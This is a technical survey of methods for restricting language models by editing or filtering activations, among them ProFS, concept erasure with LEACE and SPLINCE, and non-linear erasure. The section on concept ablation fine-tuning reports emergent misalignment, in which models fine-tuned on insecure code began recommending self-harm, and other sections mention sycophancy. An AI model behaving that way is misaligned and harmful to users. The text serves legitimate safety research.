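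If the developer edits only the multilayer perceptrons, attention can still write to the residual stream along $b$. To match a filter that runs at every layer, the developer must edit the initial token vectors and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. No such set of edits exactly reproduces a filter that runs only at layer 10. That filter removes what has accumulated along $b$ by that point, whereas editing the first ten layers would also change what those layers pass to one another.

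The software can also run a filter only for some customers, or only when a detector flags a prompt as out-of-scope, whereas edited weights apply to every token of every request.

### ProFS: deleting toxic directions

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used a weight edit of this kind to make models produce less toxic text. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), assumes that an activation is a sum of a few parts. For a toxic sentence and its non-toxic partner, they write, in slightly different notation,

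$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Tf_i + Cg_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + Cg_i + u_i^-.$$

The vector $\mu$ carries what nearly all text has in common, such as punctuation and frequent words. The columns of $T$ are toxic directions, and those of $C$ are directions for the context, meaning the subject matter. The vectors $f_i$ and $g_i$ give the amounts of each, and the $u$ terms are noise. The model assumes that both sentences have the same context, so subtraction leaves

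$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = (a_i^+ - a_i^-)\mu + Tf_i + (u_i^+ - u_i^-).$$

The toxic part is still mixed with $\mu$, which the model needs for ordinary writing. At each layer it edits, ProFS therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Compute one vector for every sentence and subtract each non-toxic vector from its toxic partner.
2. Average the non-toxic vectors to estimate $\mu$, and delete the part of each difference that lies along $\mu$.
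3. Apply SVD to the remaining differences and put the $k$ leading directions in $B$.
4. Replace $W$ with $(I - BB^\top)W$, where $W$ is the matrix that produces the multilayer perceptron's output.

Without the second step, the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium fell from 48.0 to 9.9, but its perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. With it, toxicity fell to 26.8 and perplexity rose only to 32.5. A developer restricting a model to one job could take the same precaution with the average in-scope activation.

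Uppaal and colleagues also identified the tokens that each direction most encourages. In one layer of GPT-2, the first two directions mostly encouraged profanity. The third encouraged words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth encouraged "nation" and "globalization". Deleting all four would have removed general subject matter along with the toxicity. They deleted two directions in GPT-2 and ten in each of four larger models, and they warn that choosing directions poorly can drastically harm abilities the model should keep.

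The non-toxic sentences came from Wikipedia, and an existing text-generation method produced their toxic counterparts. ProFS used 500 pairs. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on 2,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model to prefer some answers over others. They prompted every model with text chosen to provoke toxic continuations and scored the continuations with a classifier. The ability score in the table averages seven tests of reading, common sense and school science, which they ran only on the larger models.

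| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | ProFS | Ability: original | ProFS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

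The collateral loss was small, and ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models. But most of the toxicity remained, with reductions ranging from 44% in GPT-2 to 6% in OPT. ProFS edits only the perceptrons, and only from a middle layer onwards, so attention and the earlier layers can still write along the toxic directions. Some toxicity may also lie outside the directions it deletes. The results don't show which explanation matters more.

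ProFS needs very little data. Five pairs were enough to lower GPT-2's toxicity, and 50 lowered it substantially. ProFS also tolerates wrong labels, because swapping the labels of a pair changes $\delta_i$ to $-\delta_i$, which leaves $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$ and therefore the SVD directions the same. In the experiments, mislabelling half of the pairs had almost no effect on ProFS, though it would have shrunk a difference-in-means vector to nearly zero.

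The same procedure worked on a broader contrast between preferred and rejected answers. When Mistral 7B was edited using 500 examples, a language model judge preferred its responses to the original model's 78% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO. That contrast still concerns how a model answers, and the experiment didn't try to remove a body of knowledge.

### Avoiding directions that in-scope text also uses

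ProFS protects one in-scope direction, the average. Other methods compare a candidate direction's role in wanted and unwanted text more fully.

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) is an early example that combines a filter for retaining directions with one for removing them. It uses demonstrations of good behaviour, such as truthful answers, and bad behaviour, such as invented answers, and estimates how a model's activations covary with those for each kind. It then favours directions with high covariance with the good demonstrations and suppresses those with high covariance with the bad ones. Its experiments covered truthfulness and bias in six models.

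Spectral editing transferred poorly to another task. When Xenos and colleagues used it to make Llama 3.1 8B express chosen emotions, the score rose only from 16.5 to 17.7 out of 100, while difference-in-means reached 58.6. They ran it as a baseline for their own method, and it was designed for a different purpose, so this is weak evidence about how well it removes anything.

Xenos and colleagues look instead for directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. They measure all activations from a common centre, the average of the class means. For each class $c$, the matrix $S_c$ then records both how much its activations vary and how far their mean lies from that centre. For a target $t$ and a set $N$ of other classes, the method takes the leading eigenvectors of

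$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N} S_c,$$

where $r$ controls how heavily variation in the other classes counts against a direction. Suppose the target has scatter 9 along one direction and 4 along another, and the other classes average 8 and 1. PCA on the target would rank the 9 first. With $r = 1$, the contrast gives $9 - 8 = 1$ and $4 - 1 = 3$, so the second direction comes first.

In the planted-topic test, projecting the steering vector onto this subspace cut its cosine similarity with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071. The method kept 88% of its score under the skewed data, although it had no topic labels. It also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. On Gemma 2 9B, for instance, it raised the AxBench score from 0.17 to 0.84, while the next best method scored 0.53. Asking the model to include the concept scored higher still, at 1.03.

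Those scores account for some collateral loss, but not for lost knowledge. The AxBench score combines expression of the concept with fluency and instruction-following, and on emotions and personality traits the researchers required both to stay above 85%. The method also adds its filtered vector to activations, whereas a developer restricting a model would delete the subspace. Deleting it should spare directions that in-scope text uses heavily, since those score low in $A_t$, but the steering results don't establish how much ability the deletion would remove.

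LocUS, a method by Tallini and colleagues, lists words that mark an unwanted property and looks up the directions that make the model output them. It then finds the attention heads whose output can be reconstructed unusually well from a few of those directions. It adds a difference-in-means vector, restricted to the word directions, in those heads, which make up at most 5.1% of the total. The next table gives its effect on toxicity. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

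| Model | Toxic answers: unsteered | Difference-in-means | LocUS | MMLU: unsteered | LocUS | Perplexity: unsteered | LocUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 51.4% | 51.4% | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 8B | 13.2% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 28.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 72.8% | 5.8 | 9.1 |

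LocUS nearly eliminated toxic answers without lowering MMLU scores, but it made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The MMLU result is partly due to selection, because Tallini and colleagues chose the steering strength on validation data and rejected any strength that lowered the MMLU score by more than 1% or more than doubled perplexity.

Results were less consistent for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. On DeepSeek 7B, LocUS cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 10.7 to 20.4. On Llama 8B, the sycophancy score rose slightly, from 80.9 to 83.8. The researchers note that LocUS works only when a property shows up in word choice. That would be a serious restriction for a capability filter, because a model can use ordinary words to explain how to make a poison.

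### Projecting out concepts during training

All these methods change a model after its training is finished. The 2025 post *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes concept ablation fine-tuning, which aims to control what the model learns from its examples by applying the projection during further training and removing it afterwards.

The main test concerned *emergent misalignment*. When developers fine-tune a model to write code with security holes, it can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by recommending self-harm. The researchers first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and applied PCA to the change in its activations. They read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and picked out the components that seemed to represent misaligned concepts. In another version, they chose entries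 from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in a similar way. Some of the chosen directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrecy.

They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with those directions projected out. This also blocks learning along them. If $L$ is the training error, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (I - BB^\top)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'},$$

so the signal that adjusts the earlier layers has no component along the deleted directions. The PCA version reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not explain the gain, and deleting random or top-ranked components worked less well than deleting those the researchers had picked.

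The other two tasks gave models a misleading shortcut that was present in every training example. One asked for the grammatically correct pronoun in sentences where gender matched a stereotype about the profession. The other showed two multiple-choice questions at once, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning often failed when the researchers reversed the shortcut in testing. Projecting out the relevant concepts raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and sparse autoencoders did better than PCA on these tasks. The method failed when the two questions concerned subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for these closely related concepts.

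A reader of the post raised an objection that applies to removing filters in general. Projection sets the deleted component to zero, but the residual stream has no natural zero. Suppose in-scope activations average $-2$ along a direction and out-of-scope ones average $4$. Setting the component to zero moves in-scope text towards out-of-scope text. A developer can instead set it to the in-scope average with

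$$h' = h - BB^\top(h - m),$$

where $m$ is the mean in-scope activation.

The researchers replied that any constant would stop the model using the direction, but they tested whether the choice of constant affected their results. In one of the two models, changing the activations while letting the training signal through worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, while blocking only the training signal recovered most of the full method's effect. They haven't established why the models differ.

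Concept ablation fine-tuning doesn't remove an existing ability, because the model runs without the filter after training. But a developer could fine-tune a model for its intended task with the filter on, then leave it on afterward. The model might learn to do in-scope work without the deleted directions, which would reduce the filter's damage to in-scope performance. It might also learn to represent the unwanted concept in other directions, and the post lists this kind of leak as a limitation.

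### Removing a language

Toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy describe how a model answers, whereas restricting a model to one job means removing things it can do. The ability to work in a particular language is closer to what such a restriction removes. Languages also suit the contrast method unusually well, because translating a problem changes its language and little else.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, thought that separating language from reasoning might improve a model's reasoning in languages other than English. They averaged the activations at the last token of each problem separately for 11 languages. They split those 11 averages into a part common to all languages and a set of directions that distinguish them, and then reduced the component along those directions:

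$$h' = h - \lambda BB^\top h.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the removal, which is complete at $\lambda = 1$. The main experiments weakened the language component in the middle layers and added it back in the upper ones so that the model could still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy on school mathematics rose in all ten models tested, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a filter aimed at what distinguishes Swahili from other languages raised accuracy on Swahili problems from 16.8% to 20.0%. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the directions with increasing strength, without adding them back, models answered in English more often. The filter changed the language the models wrote in, which is different from removing their ability to understand other languages.

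Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much of a language such directions capture. They built the directions in the same way and also by applying PCA to differences between translations of the same problem. On MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems used in both studies, ten directions captured between 24% and 46% of the variation due to translation at the layers where they captured least. Ten directions from ordinary PCA, which uses no language labels, sometimes captured as much.

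They then deleted the directions completely and tested whether probes could still identify the language. In three of the four models, deleting ten directions cut the accuracy of a probe trained on unfiltered activations from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But a new probe trained on the filtered activations was right at least 99.7% of the time, at every layer and even after the deletion of 100 directions. Information about the language therefore survived the filter, but each probe used only one layer, so the results don't show whether the rest of the model uses that information.

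Punglia and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B with 37 versions of the filter, each a milder edit than full removal at every layer. Without a filter, the model gave a correct answer in the language of the problem 62.6% of the time. The most accurate version raised mathematical accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%, and only 53.8% of answers were both correct and in the right language. The version that did best on both criteria together deleted a single direction and reached 64.2%. This gain of 1.6 points is tentative because the researchers selected and tested the filter on the same problems.

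Much the same trade-off occurs without the filter. Giving Qwen 2.5 7B worked examples in Chinese for problems in nine other languages raised accuracy by 3.4 points and cut the share of answers in the right language by 95 points. This suggests that the filter's gains came at least partly from shifting the model towards a language in which it reasons better.

These results illustrate how removing a skill differs from removing a tone. A toxic sentence has a polite version with nearly the same content, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other can isolate the toxicity. Suppressing toxicity also only requires shifting the model to another way of answering that it can already produce. Translations provide equally good pairs for languages, but the resulting directions mark which language is in use and don't contain the ability to understand it. Most skills lack such pairs. A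 virology question can't keep its content without requiring virology, so the developer has to pair it with a question about something else. The difference between their activations then reflects how the model represents a question's subject, and deleting it may prevent the model from recognizing that a question is about viruses while leaving it able to retrieve the facts.

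## What linear erasure can prove

A probe may still be able to tell two kinds of text apart after a filter deletes the directions along which they differ most. Punglia and colleagues deleted as many as 100 language directions, and a newly trained probe could still identify the language. Researchers who study *concept erasure* first define what a probe must be unable to do, then derive an edit that guarantees it. For linear probes, this problem has an exact solution. Most of the research concerns fairness, such as removing gender from the vectors that a hiring system computes from CVs, but a removing filter can use the same mathematics.

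### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

Let $Z$ be 1 for out-of-scope text and 0 for in-scope text. A linear probe computes a score $w^\top h + b$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. The activations *linearly guard* $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant score. Convex losses include the log loss commonly used to train probes.

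Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that activations linearly guard $Z$ exactly when their average is the same for every value of $Z$. If $p$ is the share of out-of-scope text, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average out-of-scope and in-scope activations, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, Z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Equal averages and zero covariance are therefore the same condition.

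If both groups have the same average activation, a linear probe with a convex loss can do no better than giving every text the same score. The probe's average score on a group is the score it gives to the group's average activation, so both groups have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score. Equal averages are also necessary. At the best constant score, the gradient of the log loss with respect to $w$ is $-\operatorname{Cov}(h, Z)$. If the averages differ, this covariance is nonzero, and a small change in $w$ lowers the loss.

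The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose an activation is a single number that equals 1 for three-quarters of out-of-scope texts and $-3$ for the rest, and $-1$ for three-quarters of in-scope texts and 3 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained with log loss gives the number no weight. Yet classifying every positive number as out-of-scope is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how reliably a score ranks members of one group above members of the other. A linear score's AUROC can be better than chance even when the group averages are equal.

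### From repeated projection to a formula

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in 2020. It trains a linear probe for $Z$, removes the direction of the probe's weights from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe can predict $Z$. It usually needs many rounds, because the weights that best predict a concept may not point in the same direction as the shift the concept causes.

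An example with two-coordinate activations shows the problem. Suppose half the texts are out-of-scope, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The average out-of-scope activation differs from the average in-scope one by $\delta = (2, 1)$. A probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to $(0.5, 1)$, because least squares discounts the coordinate that varies more. Deleting that direction leaves an average difference of $(1.2, -0.6)$, so a second probe can still distinguish the two kinds of text. Deleting the second probe's direction too leaves nothing of the activation.

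R-LACE (2022) replaced the rounds with what *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as an adversarial game. Training adjusts a linear probe to recover the concept while adjusting a projection to make the probe fail. A limit on the projection's rank controls how many dimensions it can delete.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs neither rounds nor a game. Among all edits of the form $Ah + c$ that bring the covariance with $Z$ to zero, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change:

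$$h' = h - W^{+}PW\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

The factors act from right to left:

1. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[h]$ measures the activation from the average over both kinds of text.
2. $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, *whitens* the result. Every direction now has variance 1 and none correlates with another. (The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the activations vary in every direction.)
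3. $P$ projects onto the column space of $W\operatorname{Cov}(h, Z)$, the whitened directions that correlate with $Z$.
4. $W^{+}$ returns the result to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from $h$.

In the two-number case, $W$ halves the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so it turns $\delta$ into $(1, 1)$. $P$ then projects onto the line through $(1, 1)$, and

$$W^{+}PW = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

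This matrix maps $(2, 1)$ to itself, so subtracting its output removes the whole difference between the averages. An activation at $(2, 0)$ relative to the mean moves to $(1, -0.5)$. The average squared change is 2.5.

A difference-in-means filter, which deletes $\delta$ with an ordinary perpendicular projection, also makes the averages equal, but its average squared change is 3.4. It uses $\delta$ both to measure how much of the concept an activation contains and to subtract it. LEACE also subtracts along $\delta$, but measures with the probe's weights, $(0.5, 1)$. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two methods are the same when the activations have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

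For a concept with $k$ classes, LEACE deletes at most $k - 1$ dimensions. Belrose and colleagues tested it on short biographies that BERT, an older language model, had turned into vectors. LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close to this result but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did not come close. After LEACE's edit, a classifier identified the person's profession 77.3% of the time, down from 79.3%.

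The typical gap between the rates at which the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap widened again to 0.158, even though the vectors still linearly guarded gender. Men's and women's vectors can have equal averages across all the biographies and still differ within a profession, as long as the differences cancel out overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global guardedness from guardedness within each group of the task. A filter could have the same weakness if the activations for medical and software questions had equal averages overall but different averages among, say, questions about dosage calculators.

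### Testing what a model uses

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to study models through a method they called *amnesic probing*. They removed a concept from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became, which indicates whether the model was using the concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE, removing part of speech, which had 18 classes such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a probe could still do better than guessing the most common class.

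INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so much of its damage may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

LEACE deletes so little that it could be applied at every layer, a procedure called *concept scrubbing*. The filters were fitted in order from the first layer to the last, as in SliceGPT. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text. SAL (spectral attribute removal) deletes the same concept with a perpendicular projection, and the random filter deletes the same number of dimensions without regard to the concept. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

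| Model | Unmodified | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting 17 random dimensions had almost no effect, but deleting the part-of-speech dimensions made the models much worse at predicting text. Pythia 12B ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context. So these models depend heavily on information that a linear probe can read, and a linear filter can change their behaviour. But every task needs grammar, and the models lost it even though the edit was chosen to be as small as possible.

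### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE keeps the edit small without considering what the model needs to do. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a label $Y$ for the task that the edit should spare. Their paper calls the method SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. For activations measured from their mean, it finds the matrix $A$ that minimises the average squared change subject to

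$$A\operatorname{Cov}(h, Z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A\operatorname{Cov}(h, Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(h, Y).$$

These conditions are the formal counterpart of removing an out-of-scope concept while keeping in-scope behaviour. The solution is

$$A = W^{+}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W.$$

The columns of $U$ span the whitened directions that don't correlate with the concept $Z$. The columns of $V$ span a subspace of the same dimension that includes the directions correlated with the task $Y$. Multiplying by $U^\top$ discards the directions correlated with $Z$, and the remaining factors reconstruct what is left within the span of $V$. No solution exists if $Y$ and $Z$ correlate with the same direction, because the edit would have to both delete and keep that direction.

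Suppose that in the two-number case the task correlates with the activations along $(1, 0)$. Write $s = h_1 - 2h_2$ for an activation measured from its mean. All three edits delete $\delta$ and keep the number $s$, but they write it along different directions:

| Edit | Output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---:|
| Perpendicular projection | $s \times (0.2, -0.4)$ | 3.4 |
| LEACE | $s \times (0.5, -0.25)$ | 2.5 |
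| SPLINCE | $s \times (1, 0)$ | 5.0 |

SPLINCE leaves the task's covariance unchanged, but it changes the activation twice as much as LEACE does. Holstege and colleagues prove, and the table illustrates, that all three edits lead to the same predictions if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights. This is because the classifier can recover $s$ from wherever the edit put it. The choice of edit matters when the part of the model that reads the activation stays fixed, as it does after a filter in a deployed model.

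They tested this by editing the last layer of three Llama models, aiming to remove gender stereotypes about professions and keep the facts. Some professions in the prompts had a stereotypical link to men, such as "plumber", and others had a factual one, such as "waiter" as opposed to "waitress". Each number below is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

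| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the stereotype's influence, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence in every model. But preserving a covariance evidently doesn't always preserve behaviour, since SPLINCE raised the factual influence by more than half in the Llama 2 models and cut it by 29% in Llama 3.

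In classification tests on professions and toxic comments, SPLINCE's lead over LEACE grew as the researchers strengthened the correlation between the concept and the task. SPLINCE also did more than the other edits to help two of three Llama models work out which profession a pronoun referred to. But the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where a developer would probably want to place a filter, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help. A developer would also need labels for everything the job requires, and a company's assistant does many things that nobody has labelled.

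### Where the guarantee stops

Belrose and colleagues' general argument for erasure is that if no classifier in a given class can predict $Z$ from the activations, the rest of the model can't use $Z$. The argument requires the classifiers to be expressive enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers are not, because the layers after the filter are non-linear.

Suppose out-of-scope activations lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and in-scope ones at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, all equally often. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every out-of-scope text and $-1$ for every in-scope one. A multilayer perceptron can approximate that product, and the next layer could read it linearly. Erasing at every layer removes this linear signal at each filter, but the perceptron inside a layer still has access to the product. Belrose and colleagues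 reply that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, so non-linear erasure may be unnecessary in practice. Their part-of-speech results support this for one broad concept. They also wonder whether a model trained under such a filter would learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

Gradual shrinking doesn't provide even the linear guarantee, because it can be reversed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines $I - C$, the filter that shrinks the directions a conceptor would keep. Across three models and seven concepts, probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy with and without the filter. LEACE and INLP did lower the accuracy of new probes, but the paper warns that this doesn't show what the model would write, since the researchers generated no text after erasure.

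The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of text used to compute the averages. Suppose medical questions differ from in-scope ones by $(2, 1)$ on average in the developer's examples, but by $(2, 0)$ among real users. The LEACE filter from the two-number case would leave a difference of $(1, -0.5)$, which a linear probe could detect. Even without this mismatch, averages from a finite sample are only estimates.

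### Erasing against non-linear readers

Full protection requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of $Z$, so their whole distribution, not just their average, must be the same for every value of $Z$. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody could achieve this without destroying other information, unless they knew in detail how the data was generated. One difficulty is that an activation could in principle hold $Z$ in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open.

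In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) rather than covariance alone. HSIC combines the covariances between non-linear functions of the activation and functions of $Z$. With suitable functions, it is zero only if the activation and $Z$ are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to lower the HSIC step by step while keeping other information readable. They tested the resulting vectors with several kinds of non-linear probe, and the best probe scored close to chance. After the best earlier methods, probes on the same BERT vectors scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

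Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code and $Z$. They penalise dependence between the code and $Z$ during training. Because the second network receives $Z$ separately, the code only needs to hold the activation's other information. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of $Z$, the code removes $Z$ and keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of $Z$, and it doesn't show that training meets either condition.

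Their code still allowed 74% accuracy on professions when probes for gender were at about 56%, roughly chance. By their measurements, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% when it used the profession labels. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) instead predicts each activation's group and maps the groups onto a common distribution. Wrong predictions prevent a perfect match, but probes still fell to chance, and profession accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 70.2%. The set-ups differ, but all these methods lost more accuracy than LEACE, which lost two points and has a weaker guarantee.

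How much other information is lost depends on the model as well as the method. Akbari and colleagues found that profession accuracy fell much less with vectors from DeepSeek 7B, and only slightly when Obliviator could use the profession labels. They infer that more capable models represent gender and profession more separately. When they skewed the samples so that one dialect of English appeared mostly in happy messages and another mostly in sad ones, erasing the dialect destroyed more information about sentiment.

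Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information any method could keep. If the edited activation $f(h)$ carries no information about $Z$, then

$$I(f(h); h) \le H(h \mid Z).$$

The left side is how many bits the edited activation preserves about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once $Z$ is known. Suppose four activations are equally likely, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ from in-scope text and $x_3$ and $x_4$ from out-of-scope text. Identifying an activation takes two bits, and $Z$ provides one of those bits. A filter that sends $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one output and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another reaches the limit, since it hides $Z$ and keeps the other bit.

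A one-bit loss is small, but the analysis assumes a favourable setting with a finite set of activations, none of which occurs in both groups. The researchers also think the limit can be reached only if the groups' probabilities match after reordering. In their synthetic tests, INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but leaked the concept, while two non-linear methods removed the concept along with much of the other information.

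The limit also counts bits whether or not the model can use them. The example filter could equally pair $x_1$ with $x_4$. Saillenfest points out that infinitely many such maps satisfy the conditions, including ones that distort the activation space arbitrarily. A newly trained classifier could learn to read a scrambled activation, but a deployed model's layers are fixed and could not adapt to it.

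Most of these experiments trained new classifiers on the edited vectors, so they don't show that a language model could keep working with the same edits applied. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's output may not even have the original number of dimensions, and addresses part of the problem by keeping edited activations close to ones that occur naturally. Simai and colleagues edited a working model, Qwen2.5 7B, at its final layer. They cut the toxicity of its text from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. However, they shifted every activation towards the non-toxic version rather than erasing the concept.

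### A capability has no obvious label

All these methods need a value of $Z$ for every example. Each example has one when $Z$ is the gender of a biography's subject or the part of speech of a word. But the ability to answer questions about viruses is not a property of any one text, so a developer has to choose a label to stand in for it.

The natural choice for $Z$ is the subject, with $Z = 1$ for text about virology. LEACE then deletes a single dimension, which has the same weakness as deleting a contrast direction. Virology questions all have $Z = 1$, so the edit leaves nearly all the differences between them in place. Even perfect non-linear erasure of the subject would be meant to keep those differences, because they count as information other than $Z$.

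Labelling each question with its correct answer targets the knowledge more directly, but the guarantee would then cover only the answers on the list. Each answer is also a separate class, and with $k$ classes LEACE may delete up to $k - 1$ dimensions, so erasing 4,097 answers could delete all 4,096 dimensions of a typical model's activations. A third option is to label each question by whether the model answers it correctly. That label separates easy questions from hard ones, so erasing it would remove signs of difficulty from the activations, and the model would still answer the questions.

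Researchers who try to erase knowledge usually define success by the model's behaviour. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which edits a model's weights, starts from a set of questions about a subject such as Harry Potter. The edited model should do no better than chance on those questions and as well as before on everything else. A developer can apply the same standard to a filter, but no covariance condition guarantees that the filter meets it, so the developer has to test the filtered model.

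## Filtering with sparse autoencoders

PCA, contrast methods and linear erasure give a developer at most as many separate directions as an activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on unlabelled activations, learns a dictionary of directions several times larger. The developer then checks what activates each entry and chooses which entries the model may use.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

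An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It encodes an activation $h$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, then decodes $z$ into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$z = s(Ah + a), \qquad \hat h = Dz + d.$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each dictionary entry, and $a$ holds one offset per entry. The function $s$ replaces negative values with zero, and some versions also zero out small positive values. An entry *fires* when its number in $z$ is above zero. Column $i$ of $D$ is the direction $D_i$ that entry $i$ contributes, and $d$ is a fixed vector. The approximation is $d$ plus a weighted sum of the directions of the entries that fired.

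A common training objective is to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises codes in which many entries are active at once. Many of the experiments below used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One SAE for the smaller model turns an activation of 2,304 numbers into about 16,000, of which roughly 59 are above zero for an average token.

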